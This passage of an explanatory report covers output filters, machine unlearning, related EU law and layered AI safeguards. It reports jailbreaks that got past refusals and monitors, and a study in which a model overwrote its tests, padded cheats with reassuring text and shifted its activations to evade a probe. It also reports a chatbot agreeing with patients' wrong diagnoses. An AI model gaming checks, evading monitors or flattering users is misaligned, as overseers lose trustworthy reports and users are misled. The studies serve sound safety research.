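For a rule that fails the test, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts. These mistakes may still be rare, since all those texts together might appear once in a billion replies. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error. A limit on output length makes a perfect filter possible in principle, because the number of possible texts is then finite. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ sequences of 1,000 tokens, so nobody could list the forbidden ones.

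In practice, many rules depend on information that the output doesn't contain:

| Rule | What the filter needs besides the output | Can it decide exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase from a fixed list | The list | Yes |
| A refund form has the right fields and values | The schema | Yes |
| No other customer's phone number in standard formats | Customer records | Yes, if the records are complete |
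| The answer is harmless in context | The conversation and a judgment about harm | No |
| A program never takes a forbidden action | Everything the program might do | Not for all programs |
| The text has no hidden meaning | What the reader knows | No |
| Several answers don't combine into a forbidden one | The user's other answers and existing knowledge | No |

Amer and colleagues recommend stating rules about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate for a specified use and kind of attacker. When the danger lies in an action, a system can often check the action itself. No filter can determine from the text of every program whether it will delete files, but a monitor that checks each command before it runs can stop every deletion if no command bypasses it. The retailer's payment program similarly blocks a second refund for the same order, whatever the assistant wrote.

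## If an output is blocked, has the information been removed?

No, blocking an output leaves the model's weights unchanged, so they still contain anything the model has memorised. This hardly matters for the retailer, because the leaked phone number came from its order database. It matters more when a model has memorised personal data or copyrighted text and someone can run it without the filter, or when a law requires deletion.

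### Removal, suppression and retraining

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two aims of "machine unlearning", removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the effect of particular training data on the weights, while suppression makes certain outputs less likely or keeps them from users. Output filters are a form of suppression, and so is most fine-tuning that developers describe as unlearning.

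Nobody can find and delete a phone number in a model's weights as they could in a database. The surest way to remove it is to train a new model from scratch on data that does not include it. Researchers call this the "gold standard", but it is often too expensive for large models.

Retraining a model without the deleted data also doesn't guarantee that the data won't appear in its outputs. The new model has still learned what phone numbers look like, so it could generate the deleted one. It might also infer a person's illness from details in the prompt and what it learned about similar people. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw something very like him because its training data included people's own photographs of the character.

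| Method | Does the data still affect the weights? | Can users still receive the information? |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Yes | Yes, if the filter misses it |
| Fine-tuning to unlearn | Usually | Yes, but less often |
| Retraining without the data | No | Yes, by inference or chance |

To block one person's phone number, a filter needs some record of that number, so the company may have to keep the information the filter suppresses. The company can store a keyed hash instead of the number itself, but the filter must then convert every number in a reply to one standard format before checking it.

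### Filters against unlearning by fine-tuning

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Thaker, Maurya and colleagues tested whether simple prompts and filters could match fine-tuning on three unlearning benchmarks. One of these, TOFU, consists of questions about invented authors. The researchers took a Llama-2 model that had memorised the answers and used four output filters to try to suppress everything about some of these authors.

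| Filter | Blocked, 2 authors | Other answers correct | Blocked, 20 authors | Other answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked yes or no | 95% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, asked yes or no | 82.5% | 75.3% | 92.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97% | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| Search for the authors' names | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

The name search did well because almost every question named exactly one author. In ordinary conversation, a reply could describe someone without naming them. The untrained Llama filter blocked most harmless answers once the list grew to 20 authors, so a filter that works for a few deletion requests may not work for thousands.

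Prompts were less reliable. An instruction to forget the authors had no effect on TOFU. A similar instruction about Harry Potter halved Llama-2-7B's measured familiarity with the books, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%. Fine-tuning lowered that accuracy only to 55.7%.

The third benchmark, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. An output filter can't judge an answer that is a single letter, so the researchers filtered the questions. The filter lowered accuracy on biology from 63.7% to 47.5%, while a fine-tuning method called RMU lowered it to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On chemistry, the filter lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 35.3% and RMU had no effect.

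Thaker and colleagues assumed that users could reach the model only through the company's interface and would not try to defeat the safeguards. Under those conditions, only the outputs matter, and a filter can compete with fine-tuning. The tests did not measure what remained in the weights.

### Is unlearned information really gone?

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained two models to memorise the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. They used five fine-tuning methods to make the models unlearn some of these details, then examined the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers to see whether the information remained.

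After one method was applied, the model answered with nonsense when asked for postcodes, but the researchers still recovered nearly 97% of the information, measured by correct characters. They also recovered birth years, with an average error of about half a year, from a model that another method had taught to reply that it didn't know. The recovered details were not lucky guesses, because the researchers found no postcodes or insurance numbers when they ran the audit on a model trained without the data.

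The postcode test covered only five people, and the auditors had the model's weights, the questions and the format of the answers. A customer of a hosted chatbot has much less access. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) resisted recovery better than the other methods, although a wider search still did better than random guessing. Settings that resisted recovery often damaged the model's other abilities.

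Someone without the weights can still ask the same question many times. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this risk as:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Here Sᵢ is 1 if answer i reveals the forgotten fact and 0 if it doesn't, so leak@k is the chance that at least one of k answers reveals it. The table gives results on TOFU for a small Llama model.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
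|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the data | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with GradDiff | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the retrained model complicates that conclusion. Although it never saw the facts, it answered 62.2% of questions correctly at least once in 128 tries, presumably because many answers are easy to guess. The NPO model did so for 74.5% of questions. The difference of about 12 points is a fairer estimate of what the NPO model retained than the full 74.5%.

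RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and trains the model against those that leak the facts. Its score is far below what a model that didn't know the facts would get by guessing. The suppression is excellent, but such a low score suggests that the model has learned to avoid the right answers, which can leave traces in the weights. Hu and colleagues did not audit RULE.

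Two other studies found similar gaps. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, could still decode information about forgotten data from models' internal activations. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, found that how much a model seemed to have forgotten varied substantially with the language of the question.

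### Filters that block exact copies

Some filters compare a model's output with its training data and block any long match. The comparison has to be fast because the training data may be terabytes in size. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which sequences are in a set.

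A Bloom filter starts as a row of m zeros. For each stored sequence, k hash functions pick k positions in the row, and the software changes those positions to 1. To check a new sequence, the software looks up its k positions. If any of them is 0, the sequence is definitely not in the set. If all are 1, it probably is. With n stored sequences, the chance of a false match is about:

(1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ

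With ten positions per stored sequence and seven hash functions, a Bloom filter wrongly flags 0.8% of the sequences it doesn't contain. The researchers' filter for an 800-gigabyte collection took up 1.6 gigabytes because it stored only sequences that occurred repeatedly. Storing every ten-token sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

Their system, MemFree, applied the check during generation. Whenever the next token would complete a stored ten-token sequence, the software made the model choose another. This prevented every exact copy of a stored sequence, but the model sometimes made a small change in spelling, spacing or punctuation and then carried on with the memorised text. In tests without the filter, the researchers measured up to twice as much memorisation when they counted near copies as well as exact ones. They caution that their threshold for a near copy may include texts that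 a person wouldn't consider copied.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, gave users an option to block suggestions that matched public code. When tested in 2022, the filter blocked overlaps of about 150 characters, though GitHub had not published the exact method. It stopped a direct attempt to reproduce a famous function from a computer game, but Copilot produced a slightly altered version of the function when the prompt used a different style. Some prompts taken unchanged from public text also led to near copies that differed only in capitals, spacing or small errors. GitHub may have improved the filter since then.

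Exact matching is even less suitable for personal data. A phone number may be fewer than ten tokens long, so the same number in a new sentence would not match. A filter that stores only repeated sequences would also miss a number that appeared on only one web page.

### Memorised or worked out from the prompt?

A model can also produce personal data it never memorised. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested this in 32 languages on three models with known training data. They gave each model the 100 tokens that preceded an email address or phone number in its training data and checked whether it produced that address or number. The largest model (13 billion parameters) reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

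The researchers then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt:

overlap = length of the longest shared string ÷ length of the answer

If the prompt includes the fax number 020 7946 0017 and the answer is the phone number 020 7946 0018, the two numbers share ten of eleven digits, so the overlap is 0.91. The average overlap was 0.85 for the phone numbers the model got right and 0.18 for those it missed. When the researchers kept only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero for both kinds of data.

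Asking for a person's email address by name worked even less often, and about 80% of the successes were addresses at common public providers, mainly Gmail. Many of these combined the person's first and last names. When the prompt asked only for a list of phone numbers, 2,074 of the numbers the largest model generated (0.28%) were real. The researchers consider this negligible, but a filter would still have to catch those numbers.

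These models are old and small, and the study did not examine their weights or any data added after pretraining. Newer models may memorise more. But if a model infers an address from a name, deleting the address from the training data won't prevent the inference, though a filter can still block the output.

The study also tested eight methods for telling whether a text was in the training data, and none did much better than chance. A person who wants her data deleted may therefore be unable to prove from the model's behaviour that the training data included it.

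### When users run the model themselves

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the output filter. Hu and colleagues note that unlearning methods that change only the prompt or the choice of tokens have the same weakness, because they leave the original weights intact. Changing the weights helps only if the developer does it before release. As Thaker and colleagues point out, a developer can't withdraw data from versions that people already have.

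Leaving unwanted material out of the training data offers more lasting protection. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best methods applied after training, and that the protection held through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. *DETER* (2026) also trains the model against the unwanted subject during pretraining, which more than doubled resistance compared with either leaving out the data or applying RMU afterwards.

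Both studies concern attempts to teach a model a subject it lacks. That is a serious risk with weapons knowledge, because textbooks and papers are available to train on. It matters less for a private phone number, since anyone who can train the number back into the model already has it. For personal data, the greater danger is that someone extracts a number that the developer suppressed but did not remove.

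### Does blocking satisfy data-protection law?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data (Article 16) or erase their data (Article 17), with some exceptions. Whether Article 17 covers a trained model as well as its training data is still disputed. Bogen and colleagues think it would be an extreme reading to require destroying a whole model because of one person's request, since thousands of other people's data also shaped the model.

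The best precedent for blocking is a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on Google's search engine. The court required Google to remove certain links from searches for a person's name on its versions for all EU countries, and to take measures to prevent users in those countries from reaching the links, or at least "seriously discourage" them. It did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. A chatbot filter works in a similar way, except that a model may reproduce the data itself, while a search engine points to pages that others publish.

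A proposed amendment to the GDPR would explicitly allow blocking in some cases. Under a new Article 9(5), reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), a developer that found sensitive data in its training data or model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to protect the data "from being used to produce outputs" and from disclosure. In an explanation quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, the European Commission gives the example of memorised data that could be removed only by re-engineering the model.

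The rule would therefore require companies to remove the data first, with filtering as a fallback. It covers only special categories of data, such as health and religion, so it would not settle what a company must do about an ordinary phone number. The proposal was still under debate in June 2026. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think-tank report, recommended applying the duty throughout a system's life.

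Blocking can suppress a false statement more easily than it can correct one. When ChatGPT stopped writing Brian Hood's name, it could no longer repeat its false accusation of bribery, but it also couldn't say that the accusation was false. A filter could replace a known error with the right statement, but it would have to recognise the error however it was worded. The alternative is to correct the training data and retrain the model.

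### How courts have treated memorised text

In copyright law, the Munich Regional Court has ruled that memorisation can infringe even apart from any output. In July 2026 it decided a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found four infringements:

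- copying the songs for training in the United States
- copying them in Germany through memorisation in the model
- making them available to the public by offering the model
- reproducing them in outputs and making those available.

The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which holds a work in compressed form with some detail lost. A perfect output filter would have prevented the infringement in the model's outputs, but not the copying during training. It would probably not have remedied the infringement from the copy in the model either, since the songs would still be in the weights. However, the court relied on people being able to get the songs back out, which a filter makes harder.

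A Munich court has barred Suno from producing close imitations of six well-known German songs without permission, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. Suno must also pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The ruling contradicts a British judgment, in a case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI, about whether a model contains copies. The same weights may therefore count as a copy in Germany but not in the United Kingdom.

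The EU's Court of Justice may not resolve this disagreement soon. Its first case on generative AI concerns a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, whose articles Google's Gemini allegedly used in its answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges that retrieving and reusing news articles in real time can sometimes infringe publishers' rights. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), adds that he considers the questions about training inadmissible, partly because there is no evidence that Gemini's models were trained on the company's articles. His opinion is not binding, and the judges had not ruled when EconoTimes reported it in *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026).

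Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reads the Advocate General's advice as a signal that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles. An output filter could help with that, and there may be nothing to remove from Gemini's weights, since it fetches these articles from the web. But *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also considers the technical copies a system may make while retrieving an article. These copies may need the publisher's permission, depending on the circumstances, and a filter that checks only the finished answer acts after the system has made them.

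## How should training and filters be combined?

Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful outputs together miss 1% if their errors are independent, and 10% if they fail on the same cases. In general:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) · P(B misses | A misses)

The last term is the chance that check B misses an output that check A has already missed. It is 0.1 if the checks are independent and 1 if B misses everything that A misses. The formula also applies when A is safety training and B is a filter, because the filter adds protection only against the harmful replies that the trained model still writes. Those replies may be unusually hard to recognise, so a filter's average recall can overstate the protection it adds.

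The formula assumes that either check can block an output. In a cascade, both must flag it, so two independent checks with 90% recall catch only 81% of harmful outputs (0.9 × 0.9). But a cascade also blocks fewer harmless outputs. If each check wrongly flags 1% of them, the cascade blocks 0.01%, compared with about 2% when either check can block.

### Why safeguards miss the same cases

Figures that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 show that real checks can be far from independent. Its monitor examines the user's prompt and the model's response, and OpenAI reports recall for each and for the two combined. The combined recall is higher than either, so the combined figure presumably counts a case as caught if the monitor flagged either one. The table converts recall to misses.

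| Subject | Missed in prompt | Missed in response | Missed in both, if independent | Missed in both, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

In biology, when the monitor missed the response, it also missed the prompt about half the time (5.2 ÷ 10.3). In cybersecurity, it also missed the prompt 96% of the time, so checking the prompt as well caught almost no additional cases in this test. The same monitor made both checks, which probably explains much of the overlap.

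Separate safeguards can also make the same mistakes. Two guard models trained on the same public dataset will both lack examples of whatever it leaves out. Two guards fine-tuned from the same base model may both perform poorly in Hindi. If developers build every safeguard from the same written policy, a danger the policy omits will be missing from all of them. For its ChatGPT agent in 2025, OpenAI used one taxonomy of biological threats both to train the model and to build the monitors around it.

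OpenAI tries to reduce the overlap by training the model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". Using different kinds of evidence can also help. Anthropic's activation probe and text classifier made different enough errors that the pair worked better than either alone. But developers have to measure the benefit, and ordinary test cases may overstate it because an attacker will look for cases where every layer fails.

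### Training a model for the filter it will face

Training a model separately from its filter does not discourage replies that are hard for the filter to classify. Training the model to get fewer replies blocked could make this worse. Suppose the filter blocks any reply with a score of 0.5 or more. If training lowers a reply's score from 0.6 to 0.45, the reply gets through, and the training then does little to lower the score further. But at 0.45 the filter's classifications are uncertain and most often wrong.

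Ball and Haupt propose a different objective, Boundary Guidance, which they first released in October 2025. They assume that as the filter's score rises, the value of showing a reply stays the same or falls, the value of blocking it stays the same or rises, and the two are equal at the filter's threshold. The system takes whichever action is worth more, so the value of its choice is lowest at the threshold and stays the same or rises as the score moves away in either direction.

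For example, suppose t is the true probability that a reply is harmful, and a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. With a threshold of 0.5, the expected value of a decision is |1 − 2t|, which is 0.9 when t is 0.05 but only 0.1 when t is 0.45.

The training reward therefore adds the distance from the threshold to a separate score u for how useful the reply is:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

A reply with a score of 0.45 earns a bonus of 0.05. Replies with scores of 0.02 and 0.98 both earn 0.48, the second because the filter should block it reliably. Giving these two replies the same bonus is the weakest part of the argument. The theorem shows that moving further above the threshold does no harm, but not that a blocked reply is as good as a safe and useful one. It also assumes that a higher score means more danger, but a filter can give a wrong score with high confidence.

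Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts (jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary instructions), with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. Replies were at most 96 tokens long. GPT-4.1 then rated the whole system's output from 0 to 3 for harm and from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. A blocked reply got the best score for harm and the worst for helpfulness. The table gives harm first and helpfulness second.

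| Model | Before | Boundary Guidance | Trained on usefulness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.27 / 2.13 | 0.17 / 2.26 | 0.15 / 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.19 / 2.72 | 0.04 / 2.75 | 0.03 / 2.76 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.07 / 2.63 | 0.04 / 2.66 | 0.11 / 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.14 / 2.77 | 0.03 / 2.71 | 0.05 / 2.79 |

Harm fell in all four models, and helpfulness changed little except in the smallest, where it rose. The training also made scores more extreme, as intended. On jailbreak prompts, the share of the smallest model's replies scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80% to 97%.

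In the last column, training on the usefulness score alone did about as well for the 7B model and slightly better for the smallest, which makes the result less impressive. Boundary Guidance was clearly safer only for Gemma, and it made the 14B model less helpful. Ball and Haupt also did not test the method they criticise, training a model to get fewer replies blocked, so they have no direct experiment to support their explanation of why it fails.

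Dropping the usefulness score and rewarding only distance from the threshold worked well for the three larger models, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Using a weak filter, ShieldGemma 2B, had a similar effect on the 7B model, whose helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10.

Another variant shows the danger of relying on the filter to catch obvious harm. It rewarded the model for clearly unsafe replies to unsafe prompts, on the assumption that the filter would block them. The filter blocked 305 of the 14B model's replies instead of 33, but the average harmfulness of the delivered replies rose from 0.14 to 0.27. In one delivered reply, the model said it would be "delighted" to help a user cheat in a mathematics exam.

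### Does the model learn the policy or the filter?

A model rewarded for satisfying a filter may learn the filter's weaknesses instead of the policy behind it. Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this on programming problems in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). Their model, Qwen3-4B, earned 3 points for a program that passed its tests and 0.5 for one that compiled. A loophole let it overwrite the tests and earn full marks without solving the problem. The researchers then added a monitor that penalised cheating, either an activation probe or a larger language model acting as judge.

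Most runs still ended in cheating. With the judge, the model learned to surround its cheating with reassuring text. It added an explanation after the code in 29% of cheating answers, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor. With the probe, the model first used cheats that the probe already missed, and later its internal activations changed so that the probe missed more.

The researchers compared these monitors with artificial ones that were given the truth but made to return a wrong verdict at random in 10% or 30% of cases. The artificial monitors stopped cheating as well as or better than the real ones, although the real ones were at least as accurate before training. Random errors contain no pattern for a model to learn. With the 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3 points, cheating earned an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, even though it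 solved the problem only 35% of the time and was sometimes wrongly penalized.

Evasion also carried over to judges that weren't used in training. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges fell by 30–34%. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have remained accurate. Still, a developer can't assume that a second filter is independent just because it wasn't used in training. Both filters need testing again on the trained model's outputs.

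These experiments encouraged evasion especially strongly, because cheating earned a high reward. Ball and Haupt's results are more encouraging. GPT-4.1, which was not used in their training, also found less harm, so the models had not merely learned to satisfy Llama Guard. But the training was short, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the versions trained only on the filter's score as less harmful but also, except for the largest model, less helpful.

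How a developer uses the monitor also matters. Wong and colleagues found that heavier penalties for flagged answers suppressed more cheating but encouraged more evasion. Under one of the heaviest penalties, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Leaving flagged answers out of training instead stopped the model from shifting its activations away from the probe, though the model could still use cheats the probe had never recognised. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges started at about the same level.

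The researchers applied these lessons to a medical chatbot that had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses about their diagnoses. A stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier questions cut this behaviour by 23 percentage points without making the answers worse. In a test on writing biographies, similar changes cut invented facts by 86 points with a judge but only 9 with a probe. The probe caught 68% of the invented facts in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared during the model's training.

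### How OpenAI and Anthropic layer their safeguards

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI gave it four layers of protection against biological misuse:

- **Training.** The model learned to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed practical help on dual-use topics.
- **Topic filter.** A fast classifier decides whether a message, a tool call or the final output concerns biology.
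- **Reasoning monitor.** A slower model reads anything about biology, assigns it to a category of threat and decides whether the user may see it.
- **Account enforcement.** Automated systems and human experts look for users who seek weapons, and ban them.

The topic filter had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning monitor, on examples chosen to be difficult, had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. The system catches a dangerous reply only if both recognise it, so the combined recall would be about 80% if their errors were independent. The true figure could be higher, because openly dangerous biology is probably easier to identify as biology than the average message.

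The trained model alone responded safely to 87.9% of prompts from expert red-teamers and 96.9% of difficult prompts resembling real traffic. Multiplying the model's failure rates by the monitor's would be wrong because they come from different test sets, and the monitor's set included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that persistent users may find a jailbreak that keeps working and that a banned user can open another account.

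By 2026, OpenAI had added classifiers that read the activations of its larger models. If they detect a possible problem, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while another check determines whether to continue. Tests of GPT-5.6 provide rare evidence of how much the blocking layers add. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks using the best general jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, about the same as without a jailbreak. With blocking on, it solved 10.0%, and after further fixes it solved none. The model's own refusals therefore gave almost no protection against this attack.

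The fixes did not make the system secure. The UK AI Security Institute found general jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests, often within hours, and expected to find more. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, which ordinary attackers can't.

OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but greatly improved the training. The model alone refused 98.2% of a fixed set of jailbreaks about severe biological risks, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had built the set to defeat its earlier models, which partly explains Sol's low score. The table compares the two models on other biology tests. The last two rows come from SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested the models with safeguards on.

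| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk prompts handled safely, model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use prompts handled safely, model alone | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless prompts not refused, model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Harmful requests refused, with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed, with safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra is stricter on every measure, so it refuses more harmless requests. The full system's refusal rates look worse than the model's safety scores because the two tests use different prompts and because a reply can count as safe in OpenAI's test without being a refusal.

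Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes flagged biology requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people could use it for other subjects while researchers refined the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by 85% after the researchers rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. The classifier still has a deliberate safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers too.

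The two companies' error rates are hard to compare. OpenAI mostly reports recall on difficult examples, which does not measure how often the filters affect ordinary users. Anthropic has published refusal rates on real traffic and counts of successful attacks, but readers cannot tell from an 85% fall in fallbacks how many of the remaining ones are mistakes or how many dangerous requests get through. A buyer would need recall and false positive rates for the same version at the same threshold.

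### Keeping data from the model

A jailbreak can't extract a phone number that the model never received. OpenAI filters its training data partly to reduce the personal information in it, but for a company like the retailer, it matters more to limit what the assistant can fetch. A delivery tool could return only the arrival time instead of the whole order record. If a message must include a phone number, the model can write a placeholder for the messaging program to fill in.

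This layer combines well with an output filter because the two tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose a software bug puts the wrong customer's record in the prompt once in 10,000 conversations, the model repeats the customer's phone number in 20% of those cases, and the filter misses 5% of the phone numbers. If the failures are independent, a phone number leaks once in a million conversations (0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.05).

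The two layers can still fail for the same reason. If the database lists another person's number under the customer's name, the tool will fetch it and the filter, which checks the same database, will let it through. Withholding data also makes the assistant less useful, since it can't explain why a refund was late without access to the order's history.

### Which control for which constraint?

The best main control depends on whether a program can check the rule exactly. The table gives a reasonable starting point for a company that runs its own assistant.

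| Constraint | Main control | Backup | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-format identifiers, such as card numbers | Patterns with validity checks on the output | Keeping the numbers out of the prompt | Unusual formats, such as digits written as words |
| Names | Trained detector | Keeping unneeded records out of the prompt | A description that identifies someone without a name |
| Dangerous instructions | Exchange classifier with a low threshold | Safety training and account review | New jailbreaks, and harmless pieces that add up |
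| Access rights | Permission check before the system fetches data | Comparison of the output with the user's own records | Wrong records or a stolen login |
| Machine-readable actions | Schema validation and a permission check in the receiving program | Spending limits and human approval | A valid, permitted action with the wrong value |
| Subtle bad advice | Training with a capable judge | Review by an expert or another model | Errors that the reviewer also believes |

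The order is most debatable for dangerous instructions. Astra's trained refusals now stop most known jailbreaks, and a company that can't afford a good classifier may have to depend on training. But GPT-5.6's refusals failed almost completely against one strong attack that the blocking layers mostly stopped. Where the harm could be severe, the classifier should therefore be able to stop a reply even when the model fails to refuse.

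Output filters have difficulty catching subtly bad advice, because a wrong diagnosis can be as polite and well formed as a right one. Having a second model review the answer helps only if that model is more accurate on the subject than the one that wrote it, or can check the answer against a source the first model did not use.
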